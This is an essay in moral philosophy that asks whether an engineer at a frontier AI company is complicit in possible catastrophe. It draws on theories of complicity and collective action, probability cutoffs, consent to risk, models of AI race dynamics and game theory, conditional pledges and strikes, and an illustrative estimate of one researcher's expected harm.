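*Participation and Degrees* (Wieland 2021) defends a version in which the reason not to take part can be stronger or weaker. In its example, thousands of people stand on a cliff beside a boulder that blocks a man's sunlight. The man offers them money to push it, but if enough of them push, it will kill people in the town below. The more likely the group is to cause the deaths, the stronger each person's reason not to join, and the reason is strongest when enough people are already pushing. Wieland defends this by appealing to the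 attitudes that joining expresses. On his view, the engineer's tiny effect does not excuse her, though a low probability that the company's work will end in disaster would weaken the case against her.

### Degrees of complicity

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), treat complicity as a matter of degree. It depends on how bad the main wrong is, how much a person contributes to it, what she knows, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. According to Katz, their minimum conditions are that a person voluntarily makes a causal contribution to someone else's wrongdoing and knows, or is in a position to know, that she is doing so. An act that meets these conditions is wrong to some degree, but it may still be justified, all things considered.

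A person can contribute causally to an outcome without making a difference to it. Katz imagines that 10,000 strangers each throw a rock at a man. All the rocks hit him at once, and ten would have been enough to kill him. No single thrower made the difference, but it seems plain that each contributed. Lepora and Goodin count an act as a causal contribution if it could have been decisive had events gone a little differently, for example if all but ten of the rocks had missed. An engineer whose company has a buffer is in a similar position, since a few resignations and a failed run might have made her work decisive. In Katz's view, someone whose efforts could never have helped is guilty at most of attempted complicity.

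A contribution can be hard to measure even when everyone agrees that it was made. *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* (Shrader-Frechette, 1987) describes a Michigan lawsuit over the drug diethylstilbestrol in which nobody could establish which manufacturer had harmed which victim. The court divided liability among the companies by market share. An engineer has no market share, and hours worked or salary would be a crude substitute.

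Shrader-Frechette also warns that contributors can escape responsibility by claiming that the other acts needed for the harm never happened. Fallout from American nuclear tests reached about 400,000 servicemen between 1951 and 1962. Thousands of them, or their survivors, later sought compensation, but the government denied that the many other exposures needed to cause illness had occurred. When she wrote, courts had awarded benefits to only ten men. After a disaster, an AI developer could use a similar defence by pointing to the many other things that had to go wrong.

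The engineer's complicity would probably be modest by Lepora and Goodin's measures. She knows a good deal, since she already believes a catastrophe is possible. She shares the company's aim of building a more capable model, but neither she nor the company wants a disaster. Her contribution is much larger than a customer's but small compared with the combined work of thousands of colleagues. Katz concludes that buying from companies that do wrong isn't usually wrong overall, because each purchase contributes so little. A full-time engineer can't rely on that conclusion as much, though she might point to good that her work does.

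But she can be complicit only if the company does wrong. If its leaders weigh the risks carefully and reasonably judge that a release will do more good than harm, the company may have done nothing wrong, even if the model later causes a disaster. So anyone who accuses her of complicity must first show that the company should not go ahead, and experts disagree about that.

If the company is reckless, its safety staff may be complicit too. Katz considers an agency that gives a government money for the arts, knowing that the government is carrying out ethnic cleansing. He thinks the agency is complicit even though its money pays only for art, perhaps because the gift lends legitimacy to everything the government does. A respected safety researcher might likewise lend legitimacy to a reckless AI company. But unlike the arts grant, her work could reduce the harm, which gives her a better justification.

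### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky (2017) holds that an act can help to bring about a result without making a difference to it. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, gives the two conditions for this. When the person acts, it must be possible that the result will fail to occur partly because too few people act that way, and also possible that it will occur partly because enough people do.

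In Asker's example, the passengers of a sinking ship scoop out water with buckets. If infallible pumps are about to start anyway, another bucketful is superfluous. Without the pumps, each bucketful can help as long as it is uncertain whether the ship will sink, even if no single bucketful determines whether it does. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, thinks people already reason this way when they vote. A supporter of Hillary Clinton could see her own vote as real progress towards a Clinton victory without thinking it would decide the election.

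On this account, the engineer's responsibility depends on whether the release is still in doubt. Early in a project, when nobody knows whether the method will work or the money will last, her work could help to bring about a release and her refusal could help to prevent one. If the release is bound to happen, her choice can do neither. Wieland points out that Nefsky's view therefore differs sharply from his own when disaster is certain. The table compares both views with Kagan's, which considers only the chance of changing the outcome.

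| Prospect of a harmful release | Reason to refuse, judged by the chance of tipping it | Reason to refuse, judged by helping to prevent it | Reason to refuse, judged by taking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to happen | None | None | Strongest |
| Still in doubt | Depends on her chance of being pivotal | Strongest near even odds | Grows with the probability of harm |
| Certain not to happen | None | None | None |

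Critics doubt that helping, in this sense, gives people a reason to act. Fanciullo, in *The Psychological Basis of Collective Action*, replaces the other donors in the water example with a machine that will add either 9,999 pints to the cart or none. The thirsty men are as likely to get enough water as before, but he expects almost everyone to agree that adding one more pint would be pointless. The engineer might be in that position if a single decision, such as whether investors will pay for a new data centre, determines whether the company can train its model.

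Asker argues that Nefsky's account fails the standards she applies to other theories. One standard is that a reason should be strong enough to outweigh a person's minor pleasure or convenience. A salary of several hundred thousand dollars is far more than a convenience, so even a reason that met this standard might not be strong enough to require the engineer to refuse.

Hindriks argues in *The Problem of Insignificant Hands* that people have a duty to contribute to a good outcome only if the prospect of success is good enough. One engineer's refusal would probably fail this test. But Hindriks adds that when too few people are willing to act, a person may have a duty to increase their number. So the engineer might have no duty to refuse alone but still have a duty to look for others who would refuse with her.

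### George the chemist

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described a man whose refusal to work on weapons would probably make matters worse. George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health and small children, and he can't find work. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. When George says he opposes such weapons, the older man replies that the research will continue without him. If George refuses, the job will go to a rival who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

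If George took the job, his family would benefit and the research would go more slowly. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total welfare, would think it obvious that he should accept, but Williams doubted that it could be obvious. His objection concerned integrity, which for him meant acting from the commitments around which a person has built his life. Utilitarianism requires George to set aside his opposition to these weapons whenever doing so would increase total welfare. Williams thought this was incompatible with the idea that people are specially responsible for what they do, as opposed to what they fail to prevent others from doing.

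George's case separates responsibility from effects even more clearly than the case of the two gunmen, because George would reduce the harm by taking part. Anyone who thinks he may refuse has to accept that something besides expected harm matters. But integrity is a limited basis for objecting to the work. It gives George a reason to refuse because of his own commitments, and his rival, who doesn't share them, wouldn't have that reason. If weapons research is wrong, it should be wrong for the rival too.

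A consequentialist could reply that the people the weapons might kill could complain that George put his conscience ahead of their lives. One of Parfit's examples supports this reply. A rescuer can save either J's life or K's arm, and knows that someone else will certainly save J if she doesn't. She ought to save K's arm, since only that choice leaves anyone better off. If good that others would do anyway doesn't count in favour of an act, it is hard to see why harm that others would do anyway should count against an act.

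Consequentialists can also give weight to George's misery at spending years on work he hates. Williams would reply that this treats George's convictions as a source of discomfort, when George holds them because he thinks they are true. Perhaps a better answer for them is that the world goes better if people are very reluctant to make weapons. A consequentialist could then admire George's character while thinking he made the wrong choice.

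The engineer can use the older chemist's argument only if she knows, as he did, who would otherwise get the job and how that person would behave. An applicant seldom knows even the runner-up's name. George would also do good by working with less zeal, but an engineer hired to speed up training couldn't do that for long without misleading her employer or losing her job. It is also uncertain whether her integrity is at stake in the way George's is, because he opposes the weapons outright, while she thinks her work might end in catastrophe and might also do a lot of good.

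### Wrongs that are only possible

If the engineer isn't sure whether she would be contributing to a wrong, she could count the wrong in proportion to its probability. If killing someone counts 100 points against an act, a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone counts 0.1 points against it. This resembles calculating expected harm, but it also works for people who care about more than the amount of harm, such as those who think killing is worse than failing to rescue. Shrader-Frechette defends a related approach, criticising Parfit for sorting acts into harmful and harmless ones when most acts raise or lower other people's risks.

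Someone with a risk cutoff would instead give no weight to a wrong whose probability was low enough. Parfit (1981) argued in *Correspondence* against writers who advised utilitarians to ignore very small chances. On one estimate, a vote in an American presidential election had a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding it. There were then 200 million Americans, so the expected benefit of voting for the better candidate was twice the average benefit to each American if that candidate won. That would justify voting unless the average benefit was less than half the burden of going to vote.

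In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines nuclear engineers who ignore every chance of one in a million or less. Each reactor component might have a one-in-a-million chance, on any day, of failing and causing a catastrophe. If ten reactors have 1,000 such components each, people run that risk 10,000 times a day and a million times in 100 days. By then the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%, if the failures are independent. An AI company could make the same mistake. If 3,000 employees each made 100 decisions a year, and every decision carried a separate one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the chance of a disaster that year would be about 26%.

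In 2006 the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith used a case about two skiers to show that cutoffs can lead to contradictory advice. They were criticising absolutists, who think it is always wrong to kill an innocent person. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him. If he means to kill them, shooting him is justified, but he may be innocent. An absolutist who never risked killing an innocent person could hardly act at all, so she might allow herself to shoot when the chance that he is innocent is below some cutoff.

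Suppose her cutoff is 5% and there is a 4% chance that the skier is innocent, so she may shoot. A second skier on another slope threatens ten other people, and there is a 4% chance that he is innocent too, so she may also shoot him. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, which is above her cutoff. So she may take either shot alone, but not both. If she instead counted each possible wrong in proportion to its probability, the second shot would double both the expected wrong and the number of people saved.

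Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in 2008 that she owes a separate duty to each skier, so she shouldn't add the two risks together. That is a good answer when the risks fall on different people, but it is less convincing for a series of AI releases that each carry a small chance of killing everyone, because the same people bear every risk. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, proposes that absolutists assign outcomes a "duty value", reject acts whose expected duty value is too low, and choose the best of the acts that remain. The cutoff therefore applies to the expected wrong instead of to the probability alone.

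Cutoffs for small benefits face the same difficulty. *Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012) quotes Parfit's discussion of the claim that giving one person an extra year of life is better than giving any number of others an extra minute each. Suppose this choice is made a million times among a million people, with a different person getting the year each time. Everyone gains a year but misses out on about a million minutes, which is almost two years.

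A person could try to avoid these results by applying her cutoff to a whole series of acts. If the engineer expects to do 2,000 tasks, each with a separate 1 in 10 million chance of contributing to a disaster, her total chance is about 1 in 5,000. With a cutoff of one in a million, she could ignore each task on its own but not the job as a whole. But a cutoff alone doesn't determine which acts to group together. She could just as well consider a week's work, or everything her team does.

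The philosopher Bradley Monton nevertheless defended ignoring tiny probabilities in 2019. Without a cutoff, a stranger could control a person's choices by threatening a large enough catastrophe, since enough deaths would outweigh any doubt that he could carry out the threat. People often justify weighing outcomes by their probabilities because doing so works out best in the long run. Monton answers that a person lives only once and may die before the rare success that would make up for all the failures. He leaves the cutoff to each person and puts his own at around 1 in 2 quadrillion. The engineer's 7 in 100 million is about 140 million times as high, so a cutoff like Monton's wouldn't excuse her.

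Petra Kosonen objects that such cutoffs depend on how finely a person divides the possible outcomes. A 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident this year becomes millions of negligible chances if the person treats an accident in each second as a separate outcome. Kosonen also argues that someone who ignores small probabilities may accept a series of trades that is certain to leave them worse off.

Another of her examples is closer to the engineer's situation. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and there are many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of hitting it. If enough of them fire, they will almost certainly stop it, but firing has a small downside. If every operator ignores her own tiny chance, nobody fires. Kosonen suggests that the operators should ask whether together they have a reasonable chance of making a difference. This again appeals to what people do together, and again raises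 the problem of deciding who belongs to the group.

Hindriks thinks the cutoff should be lower when more is at stake. After people have searched a shopping centre for an hour, they may be equally unlikely to find a lost teddy bear or a lost child, but it would be outrageous to stop looking for the child. If the cutoff fell in exact proportion to the stakes, it would become a limit on expected harm. A cutoff of 1 in a million for 1,000 deaths and one of 1 in a billion for a million deaths both allow 0.001 expected deaths. The engineer would then be multiplying probabilities by harms again and ignoring only very small expected harms.

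### People who have not agreed to the risk

The number of expected deaths doesn't show whether the people at risk agreed to bear that risk. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation without permission wrongs the patient even if it goes well. Most people who would die in an AI catastrophe never agreed to let a company risk their lives. If consent matters in this way, the engineer might wrong them by adding to the risk, even if no catastrophe happens.

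But people impose small risks on each other all the time. Drivers endanger pedestrians without asking them, and someone who goes to work with a cold may infect a colleague with a weak heart. As Shrader-Frechette observes, no situation is free of risk, and everything people do, apart from thinking, raises or lowers some risk. If it were always wrong to impose a risk without consent, most everyday activities would be wrong.

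Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, has proposed that a person may expose someone else to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. This condition would permit driving, but not every risk. Pedestrians benefit from ambulances and deliveries, and most of them impose similar risks on others at some time. Laws on licences, speed and insurance also keep the danger down. AI development might meet the condition if its benefits reached most people and the law kept its dangers under control. But at present a few companies impose most of the risk, and nobody could opt out of human extinction or be compensated for it.

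The risk looks much larger when added up across everyone than when considered for each person separately. Suppose a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people and the engineer's work makes it more likely by 1 in 100 million. Each person's chance of death rises by only 1 in 100 million, which many would accept for a small benefit, but the expected number of deaths rises by 80. Nobody has a serious complaint against her if complaints are compared one by one, but someone who adds them up would think she needs a very good reason to take the job.

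Comparing individual complaints also raises again the question of which acts to group together. If 10,000 engineers each added the same amount of risk, every person's chance of dying would rise by about 1 in 10,000, and many people would object to that.

The engineer can't ask 8 billion people for permission. Governments can set limits on their citizens' behalf, but citizens who voted against those limits haven't consented, and neither have people in other countries. But she can find out whether her employer tells the public what risks it is taking and whether it obeys existing limits. If the company hides its test results, people can't even object, and her work is harder to compare to driving a car.

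## What a person owes when rivals will not stop

The engineer's employer might admit that its work endangers people who never agreed to the risk, but argue that stopping would leave those people worse off, because a rival would build the same system anyway with fewer precautions. According to this argument, the race defence, it is better for a careful company to lead. It resembles the older chemist's argument for giving George the job, but George would have slowed the weapons research, whereas a company that wants to lead has to work fast.

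### When the race defence works

The defence compares the risk if the careful company competes with the risk if it stays out. Suppose that a catastrophe has probability *a* if the careful company leads, *b* if the rival leads without competition, and *c* if the rival leads after a race. If the careful company competes, its chance of leading is *q*. Competing then lowers the risk only if

*q × a + (1 − q) × c < b.*

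Suppose *a* is 10%, *b* is 20% and the company has an even chance of leading. If the race has no effect on the rival, *c* is also 20%, and competing cuts the risk from 20% to 15%. But if competition makes the rival hurry and raises *c* to 30%, the risk stays at 20%.

The defence therefore needs four things to be roughly true:

1. The rival is close. If it is five years behind, stopping could delay the danger by several years.
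2. The rival is less careful, so it matters who leads.
3. Competition doesn't speed the rival up enough to cancel the gain.
4. The company will spend its lead on safety, for example by using a six-month lead for six months of tests and repairs.

These are hard to satisfy together. If a rival is close enough to make stopping dangerous, the company has little lead to spend.

### Teams that cut corners

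*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013 report; 2016 journal article) uses a simple model to work out how much safety developers would give up in a race. Each team's ability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a level of precaution, *s*, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest ability minus precaution builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

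Suppose first that nobody knows how able any team is, including their own. A team that takes slightly fewer precautions raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s × e*. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in *n* if there are *n* teams. The gain and the loss balance when

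*s = µ / (e × n)*,

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. At that point no team can do better by changing its own precautions alone, which is what economists call a Nash equilibrium.

With two teams, µ = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, each team chooses a precaution level of *s* = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. A third team raises that chance to 67%, and with five teams it is 80%. A careful company that joins a race between two others may therefore make all three less careful. If enmity falls by half, two teams take full precautions and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

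All the teams in this model have the same attitude to risk, whereas the race defence supposes that one cares more than the others. But we can use the same numbers to estimate roughly how a more careful team would fare. Suppose one of two teams always takes full precautions, while the other keeps its precautions at 0.5. The careful team wins only one time in eight, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 44%. This supports the company's claim that it can't achieve much by being the only careful one. It also casts doubt on whether a company can be much more careful than its rivals and still lead.

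Armstrong and colleagues also calculated how much precaution a lead allows. If everyone knows how capable each team is, the most capable team wins, and its level of precaution is its lead over the second team divided by *e*. If it took more precautions, the second team would have reason to take a bigger risk to overtake it. With *e* = 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a precaution level of only 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster.

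Knowing more about the teams' abilities makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, µ = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas give no risk of disaster when nobody knows any team's ability, a 33% risk when each team knows only its own, and about 42% when every team knows them all. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a reason to take more risk.

### Two games

Whether a developer should hold back also depends on what it would gain if its rivals held back too. In the tables below, developers A and B each choose whether to race or hold back, and A's payoff comes first. The numbers come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025). The first set represents the situation as supporters of racing see it, and the second represents Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's own view.

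**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

**Assurance game**

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing whether B holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0). The same is true of B, so both race and get 2, although both could have had 3. Even if A learned that B was going to hold back, A would still do better by racing. For both to hold back, something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing.

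In the assurance game, A should race if B races but hold back if B holds back. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 5*p* to A and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is above one third. The exact figure is only illustrative, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to focus on the order of the payoffs, not their size. But the calculation shows why trust is useful here but useless in the prisoner's dilemma.

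Both tables describe what is good for the developers. A company that says it races for humanity's sake has to show that the world is better off when it races, so the four conditions apply again. It can't defend itself by pointing out that racing gives it the higher payoff in a prisoner's dilemma.

### The case against racing, and the best reply

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write mainly about countries. They criticise the view that a country, usually the United States, should prioritise building AGI before anyone else. Supporters of this view assume that AGI is possible soon and that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else. They also assume that it matters a great deal who that is, and that some other country is racing or soon will be.

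The paper changes the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma in three steps. The first step lowers the payoff from 2 to 1 when both sides race, because racing is more dangerous than its supporters think. Even if alignment succeeds, the winner could misuse its AI, a frightened rival could start a war to stop the leader, or people could gradually hand over power to AI systems. Laws and treaties against these dangers take time, and so does technical safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of ability.

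The second step lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because being first may not bring lasting dominance. A rival could steal the leading system, sabotage it, or stay close enough behind to defend itself. Countries that cooperate could also share safety research and agree on how to check each other's compliance, so the third step raises the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, which results in the assurance game.

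The last step is open to question because assigning a payoff of 5 assumes much of the cooperation that countries have yet to arrange. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that there are few concrete proposals for enforcing it.

Supporters of racing have a stronger reply. If a rival is already racing, most of the danger exists whatever one does. Joining in adds only a little to it and greatly reduces the chance that the rival will dominate everyone. The final table supports this reply, since A gets 1 by racing against a racing B and 0 by holding back.

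Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes others more likely to join in. They don't say what one should do about a rival that is certain to race. In 2025 they argued that no race to AGI was under way, since governments were investing relatively little, staff still moved between companies and countries, and many leading models were free to download. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still found that China didn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

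This answer works better for a government than for a company. An American developer's closest rivals may be other American developers, whatever China does, and a company can't sign a treaty. For such a company, the reply that rivals will not stop is a serious one, but its strength depends on how bad the possible outcomes are. Suppose that racing makes domination by a rival 5 percentage points less likely and human extinction 1 point more likely. If extinction is ten times as bad as domination, racing does twice as much harm as good. The reply also justifies racing only while others race, so it gives a company no reason to oppose rules that would bind every developer.

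### Whether companies could hold back together

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their precautions once and can't respond to each other afterwards. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that care only about their own profits and can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety advances at a steady rate, and whenever the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

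When the risk is low, the firms race. In a middle range, racing and holding back are both stable, as in the assurance game. When the risk is high, racing is no longer stable, because a selfish leader would rather pause than lose everything. Starting level with safety, the firms earn at least as much by keeping pace with it as by racing once the yearly rate of disaster reaches

*(1 − speed of safety) × yearly growth in profits if both race*,

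where safety's speed is a fraction of the firms' top speed. If safety advances half as fast as the firms could and their profits would grow by 20% a year, that point is 10% a year.

Fudenberg and Koh find that firms have more trouble holding back together when they can hide new systems until release, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues, however, find that knowing more makes things worse. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and keep holding back as long as the other does, while Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose only once and can use what they know only to decide how much to gamble.

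Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates what one company could achieve by slowing down alone. Three identical companies each spend half their computing on capability research, and Gan assumes this carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one of them cuts that research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35% and the risk falls to 57%. If a rule made all three cut back as far as the first, the risk would fall to 6%. So one company's restraint achieves about 27% of the risk reduction that the rule would.

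In this model, a voluntary promise to go slowly wouldn't last, because each company bears only a third of the danger that its own speed adds but gets the whole benefit of a better chance at the commercial prize. A company acting alone accepts another month's delay only if this cuts the total hazard (the danger added up over the whole period) by 8.3 percentage points, while under a common rule a cut of 0.25 points is enough.

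Gan chose the numbers to illustrate the model and did not measure them. In a variant with a 25% chance of catastrophe, the race is still faster than a common rule would allow, but by a smaller margin. With a smaller prize, a modest slowdown by one company could even make the others speed up a little. Still, if the model is roughly right, a company exaggerates when it says that stopping would change nothing. The three companies in the model are equally careful, so it leaves out the main concern behind the race defence, that the most careful company would be the one to stop.

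### From the company to the employee

Even if the race defence justifies the company's work, it doesn't automatically justify the engineer's. The defence concerns what would happen if the whole company stopped, but her choice affects only whether it has one engineer fewer. Suppose the company's safety research and its influence on laws make a catastrophe 3 percentage points less likely, while its speed makes one 2 points more likely. The company then lowers the risk overall, but an engineer whose work only adds to its speed still raises it.

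She could reply that the company has to stay near the front for its safety research to matter, and that it needs people like her to do so. This argument is more convincing if the company risks falling behind than if it has a comfortable lead. But a company that is falling behind may also be the most tempted to cut corners, as players did in the laboratory race described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

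The engineer can also check things that outsiders can't, such as whether the company repeatedly shortens its safety tests to meet launch dates. If it does, it isn't using its lead to improve safety, and she can no longer rely on the defence even if the managers still believe it. She should also be wary of the claim that her company is the careful one, because employees of three competing companies can all believe this about their own company and at most one group is right.

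An employee can sometimes be justified in working for a company whose own justification fails. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed this in 2025, when he was about to join Anthropic to help decide what character its models should have. He thought that a person who joins a harmful organisation should expect, by default, to strengthen whatever it does, but that her own work may do enough good to outweigh that. He accepted that it is a further question whether working there is permissible even when the effect is good. His answer rested on a fairly strong intuition that some safety researchers are right to work at companies he considered more likely than Anthropic to do harm overall.

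An intuition about particular colleagues is limited evidence, but the distinction is sound. A tester who finds a dangerous flaw and persuades her managers to delay a release does good even at a reckless company. The engineer who speeds up training can't claim this as easily, because the company's critics object to faster training. She might argue for better tests in meetings, but the good this does would have to outweigh any harm from the rest of her work.

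### A policy for everyone in the same position

If every careful person keeps helping to build more capable AI because the others will, none of them stops. Some people conclude that each should instead follow the policy she would want everyone in a similar position to follow. One argument for this is that it would be unfair to make an exception of herself. Another is that people who reason alike from the same evidence will probably reach the same decision, so if she holds back, she can expect others like her to do so too.

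The second argument can change the right choice even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose A thinks B will make the same choice with probability *k*. Holding back is then worth 3*k* to A, and racing is worth 2*k* + 4(1 − *k*), so holding back is better if *k* is above 80%. In the assurance game, the threshold is about 43%. Critics object that A's choice doesn't cause B's, so A would still gain by racing. People who accept this objection can set the second argument aside, but they still have to answer the one about fairness.

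Carlsmith replied to the second argument without rejecting this way of reasoning. He considered whether it would require Anthropic to drop out of the race, since one would want every developer to do so. But some current and potential developers have said things that suggest they would go ahead whatever anyone else did. Their decisions aren't suitably correlated with Anthropic's, so Anthropic can't treat its choice as a choice for them. He said some theories might tell Anthropic to follow the policy these developers would adopt if they had better values, but he found this less natural.

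This is a good reply to anyone who says that a company should stop because it would be best if they all stopped. But it doesn't justify racing at full speed. Suppose three developers reason alike and a fourth, two years behind them, will race regardless. The three can't influence the fourth, but each can expect the other two to decide as it does. If all three slowed down and lost a year of their lead, they would still be a year ahead. So the reply gives them a reason to stay ahead of the fourth developer but not to race one another.

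The reply also depends on how many developers would go ahead regardless. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development of frontier AI. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who owns a rival developer, soon voiced support. They risk little by saying so, and in Gan's model each would still gain by speeding up. But their statements make it harder to assume that they would all race whatever the others did.

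Carlsmith was discussing a company, and his reply is weaker when applied to an employee. An executive may be determined to race while many of his engineers share the doubts of the engineer in this example. If she refuses for reasons that would also persuade them, her choice is some evidence of what they will choose, and no executive can train a large model without engineers.

But the choices of candidates without such doubts aren't correlated with hers, and those candidates may replace her. Suppose a fifth of the engineers at the leading companies share her worries, and all of them leave. The companies would slow down somewhat until they filled the posts, but they would also lose the people most likely to object to a dangerous release. The engineer may well want everyone like her to refuse if they are hard to replace, and to stay and object if they aren't.

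### Pledges and strikes

The engineer can ask other people whether they reason as she does instead of guessing how many do. She and others could sign a conditional pledge, for example to stop capability work once 60% of the engineers at each of the three leading developers have signed. Nobody gives up a job before then, which answers Parfit's worry about pointless sacrifices. The threshold applies to each company separately because otherwise everyone who signed might work for the most careful one, and keeping the pledge would give the lead to a less careful company.

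Such a pledge suits people in an assurance game, who want to hold back if enough others do. In a prisoner's dilemma, each person would be tempted to keep her job and salary while the others stopped, so the pledge would need a penalty or at least some publicity. Others can fairly easily see whether an engineer has stopped working. Companies could make a similar pledge about how fast they develop AI, but they would need inspections, because a company can keep its progress secret for months.

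Anyone who relies on the race defence has a particular reason to sign. Her excuse for doing dangerous work is that others won't stop, so she should want them to stop and help bring that about when it takes little sacrifice. If she would continue even if every rival stopped, they aren't her real reason for continuing. The same goes for a company that uses the defence while lobbying against rules that would also bind its rivals. Carlsmith thinks that only the prospect of someone else building superintelligence could justify trying to build it now, and that Anthropic should be ready to support a suitable agreement to stop.

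A duty to support efforts to slow AI doesn't extend to every proposal. Fudenberg and Koh note critics' fears that government intervention would mainly protect the companies already in the lead, and an agreement that nobody can check might slow only those who honor it. But some forms of support require very little, such as signing an open letter. In 2026, more than 1,300 computer scientists signed one asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for slowing frontier AI.

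Joining a strike is much more demanding. A strike at only one company might have an effect similar to that of one company slowing down alone in Gan's model, and it could make matters worse if that company were the most careful one. A strike across all the leading developers would be closer to a common rule while it lasted. Strikers at one company could also demand something that doesn't require the company to fall behind, such as publishing its safety tests or supporting inspections of every developer.

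A duty to strike is therefore much harder to establish than a duty to sign a conditional pledge. Whether the engineer has a duty to strike depends on how many colleagues would join her, whether their demand would reduce the danger if they won, and what she would lose. An engineer with several years' salary in savings has less of an excuse for not striking than a colleague who would have to leave the country if he lost his job.

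## Calculations of one researcher's expected harm

How much the engineer should give up to avoid capability work depends partly on how much harm the work would do. Nobody can measure this, but she can estimate it by splitting the question into parts and guessing at each. The estimate will be rough, but she can use it to see which guesses affect it most and which determine whether the work is harmful at all.

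### A chain of guesses

Most of her effect would come through timing, since faster research brings forward both the dangers and the benefits of AI. Her expected harm for each year she works is then

*L × s × u × (R × P − B)*, where

- *L*, the labour share, is the percentage by which AI progress speeds up when research labour grows by 1%
- *s* is her share of all the research labour
- *u* is the part of her contribution that nobody would replace if she turned the job down
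- *R* is how much the probability of a catastrophe falls if advanced AI arrives a year later
- *P* is the number of people the catastrophe would kill
- *B* is the number of lives AI would save by arriving a year sooner.

Multiplying *L*, *s* and *u* gives the fraction of a year by which she brings AI forward. The part in brackets is the net number of deaths for each year that AI comes early. The formula treats progress as smooth, which is reasonable if she has no idea how close her company is to a tipping threshold.

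Suppose that 5,000 people do research at the frontier developers and that *L* is 0.4. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. One more researcher adds 0.02% to the labour, so progress speeds up by 0.4 × 0.02% = 0.008%. Over a year of work, that brings AI forward by about 42 minutes. If replacement makes up for 70% of her contribution, about 13 minutes remain.

Suppose that a year's delay would cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people by 1 percentage point. Each year of earlier arrival then causes 80 million expected deaths, and her 13 minutes cause about 1,900. If AI would also save 6 million lives by arriving a year sooner, her 13 minutes save about 140. Her net expected harm is nearly 1,800 deaths for each year she works.

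Her work prevents more deaths than it causes only if a year's delay cuts the risk by less than 0.075 percentage points (6 million / 8 billion). That threshold doesn't depend on any of the numbers about her personally. If she is one of thousands of researchers, or if someone else would do the work, that changes the size of her effect but not whether it is good or bad.

The 1,900 expected deaths come from a very small chance of an enormous loss. Her year of work raises the probability of catastrophe by about 1 in 4 million. Someone who ignores risks below one in a million could ignore one such year, but not five years considered together.

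### Whether people or chips set the pace

If researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to run, hiring more of them won't speed up research much, and *L* will be low. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews on this question with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. In March 2024 the interviewers asked them to imagine that their company had 30 digital copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company would have 900 times as much mental labour, but its computing power for experiments would grow only at the usual rate.

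The researchers guessed that progress would be between 2 and 20 times faster. Most thought the main constraint would be the time needed to run experiments, and one said their company already had a backlog of them. If progress grows in proportion to labour raised to the power *L*, then *L* is about 0.10 for a doubling and about 0.44 for a twentyfold increase. The example's 0.4 is therefore near the top of the range. With 0.1, an average researcher would bring AI forward by about 3 minutes a year after accounting for replacement, rather than 13.

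This is weak evidence. Forethought found the five people through its own contacts and thinks they represent researchers who expect fast progress. An answer about 900 times as much labour may also understate the effect of one extra person, because the chip shortage would worsen as labour grew.

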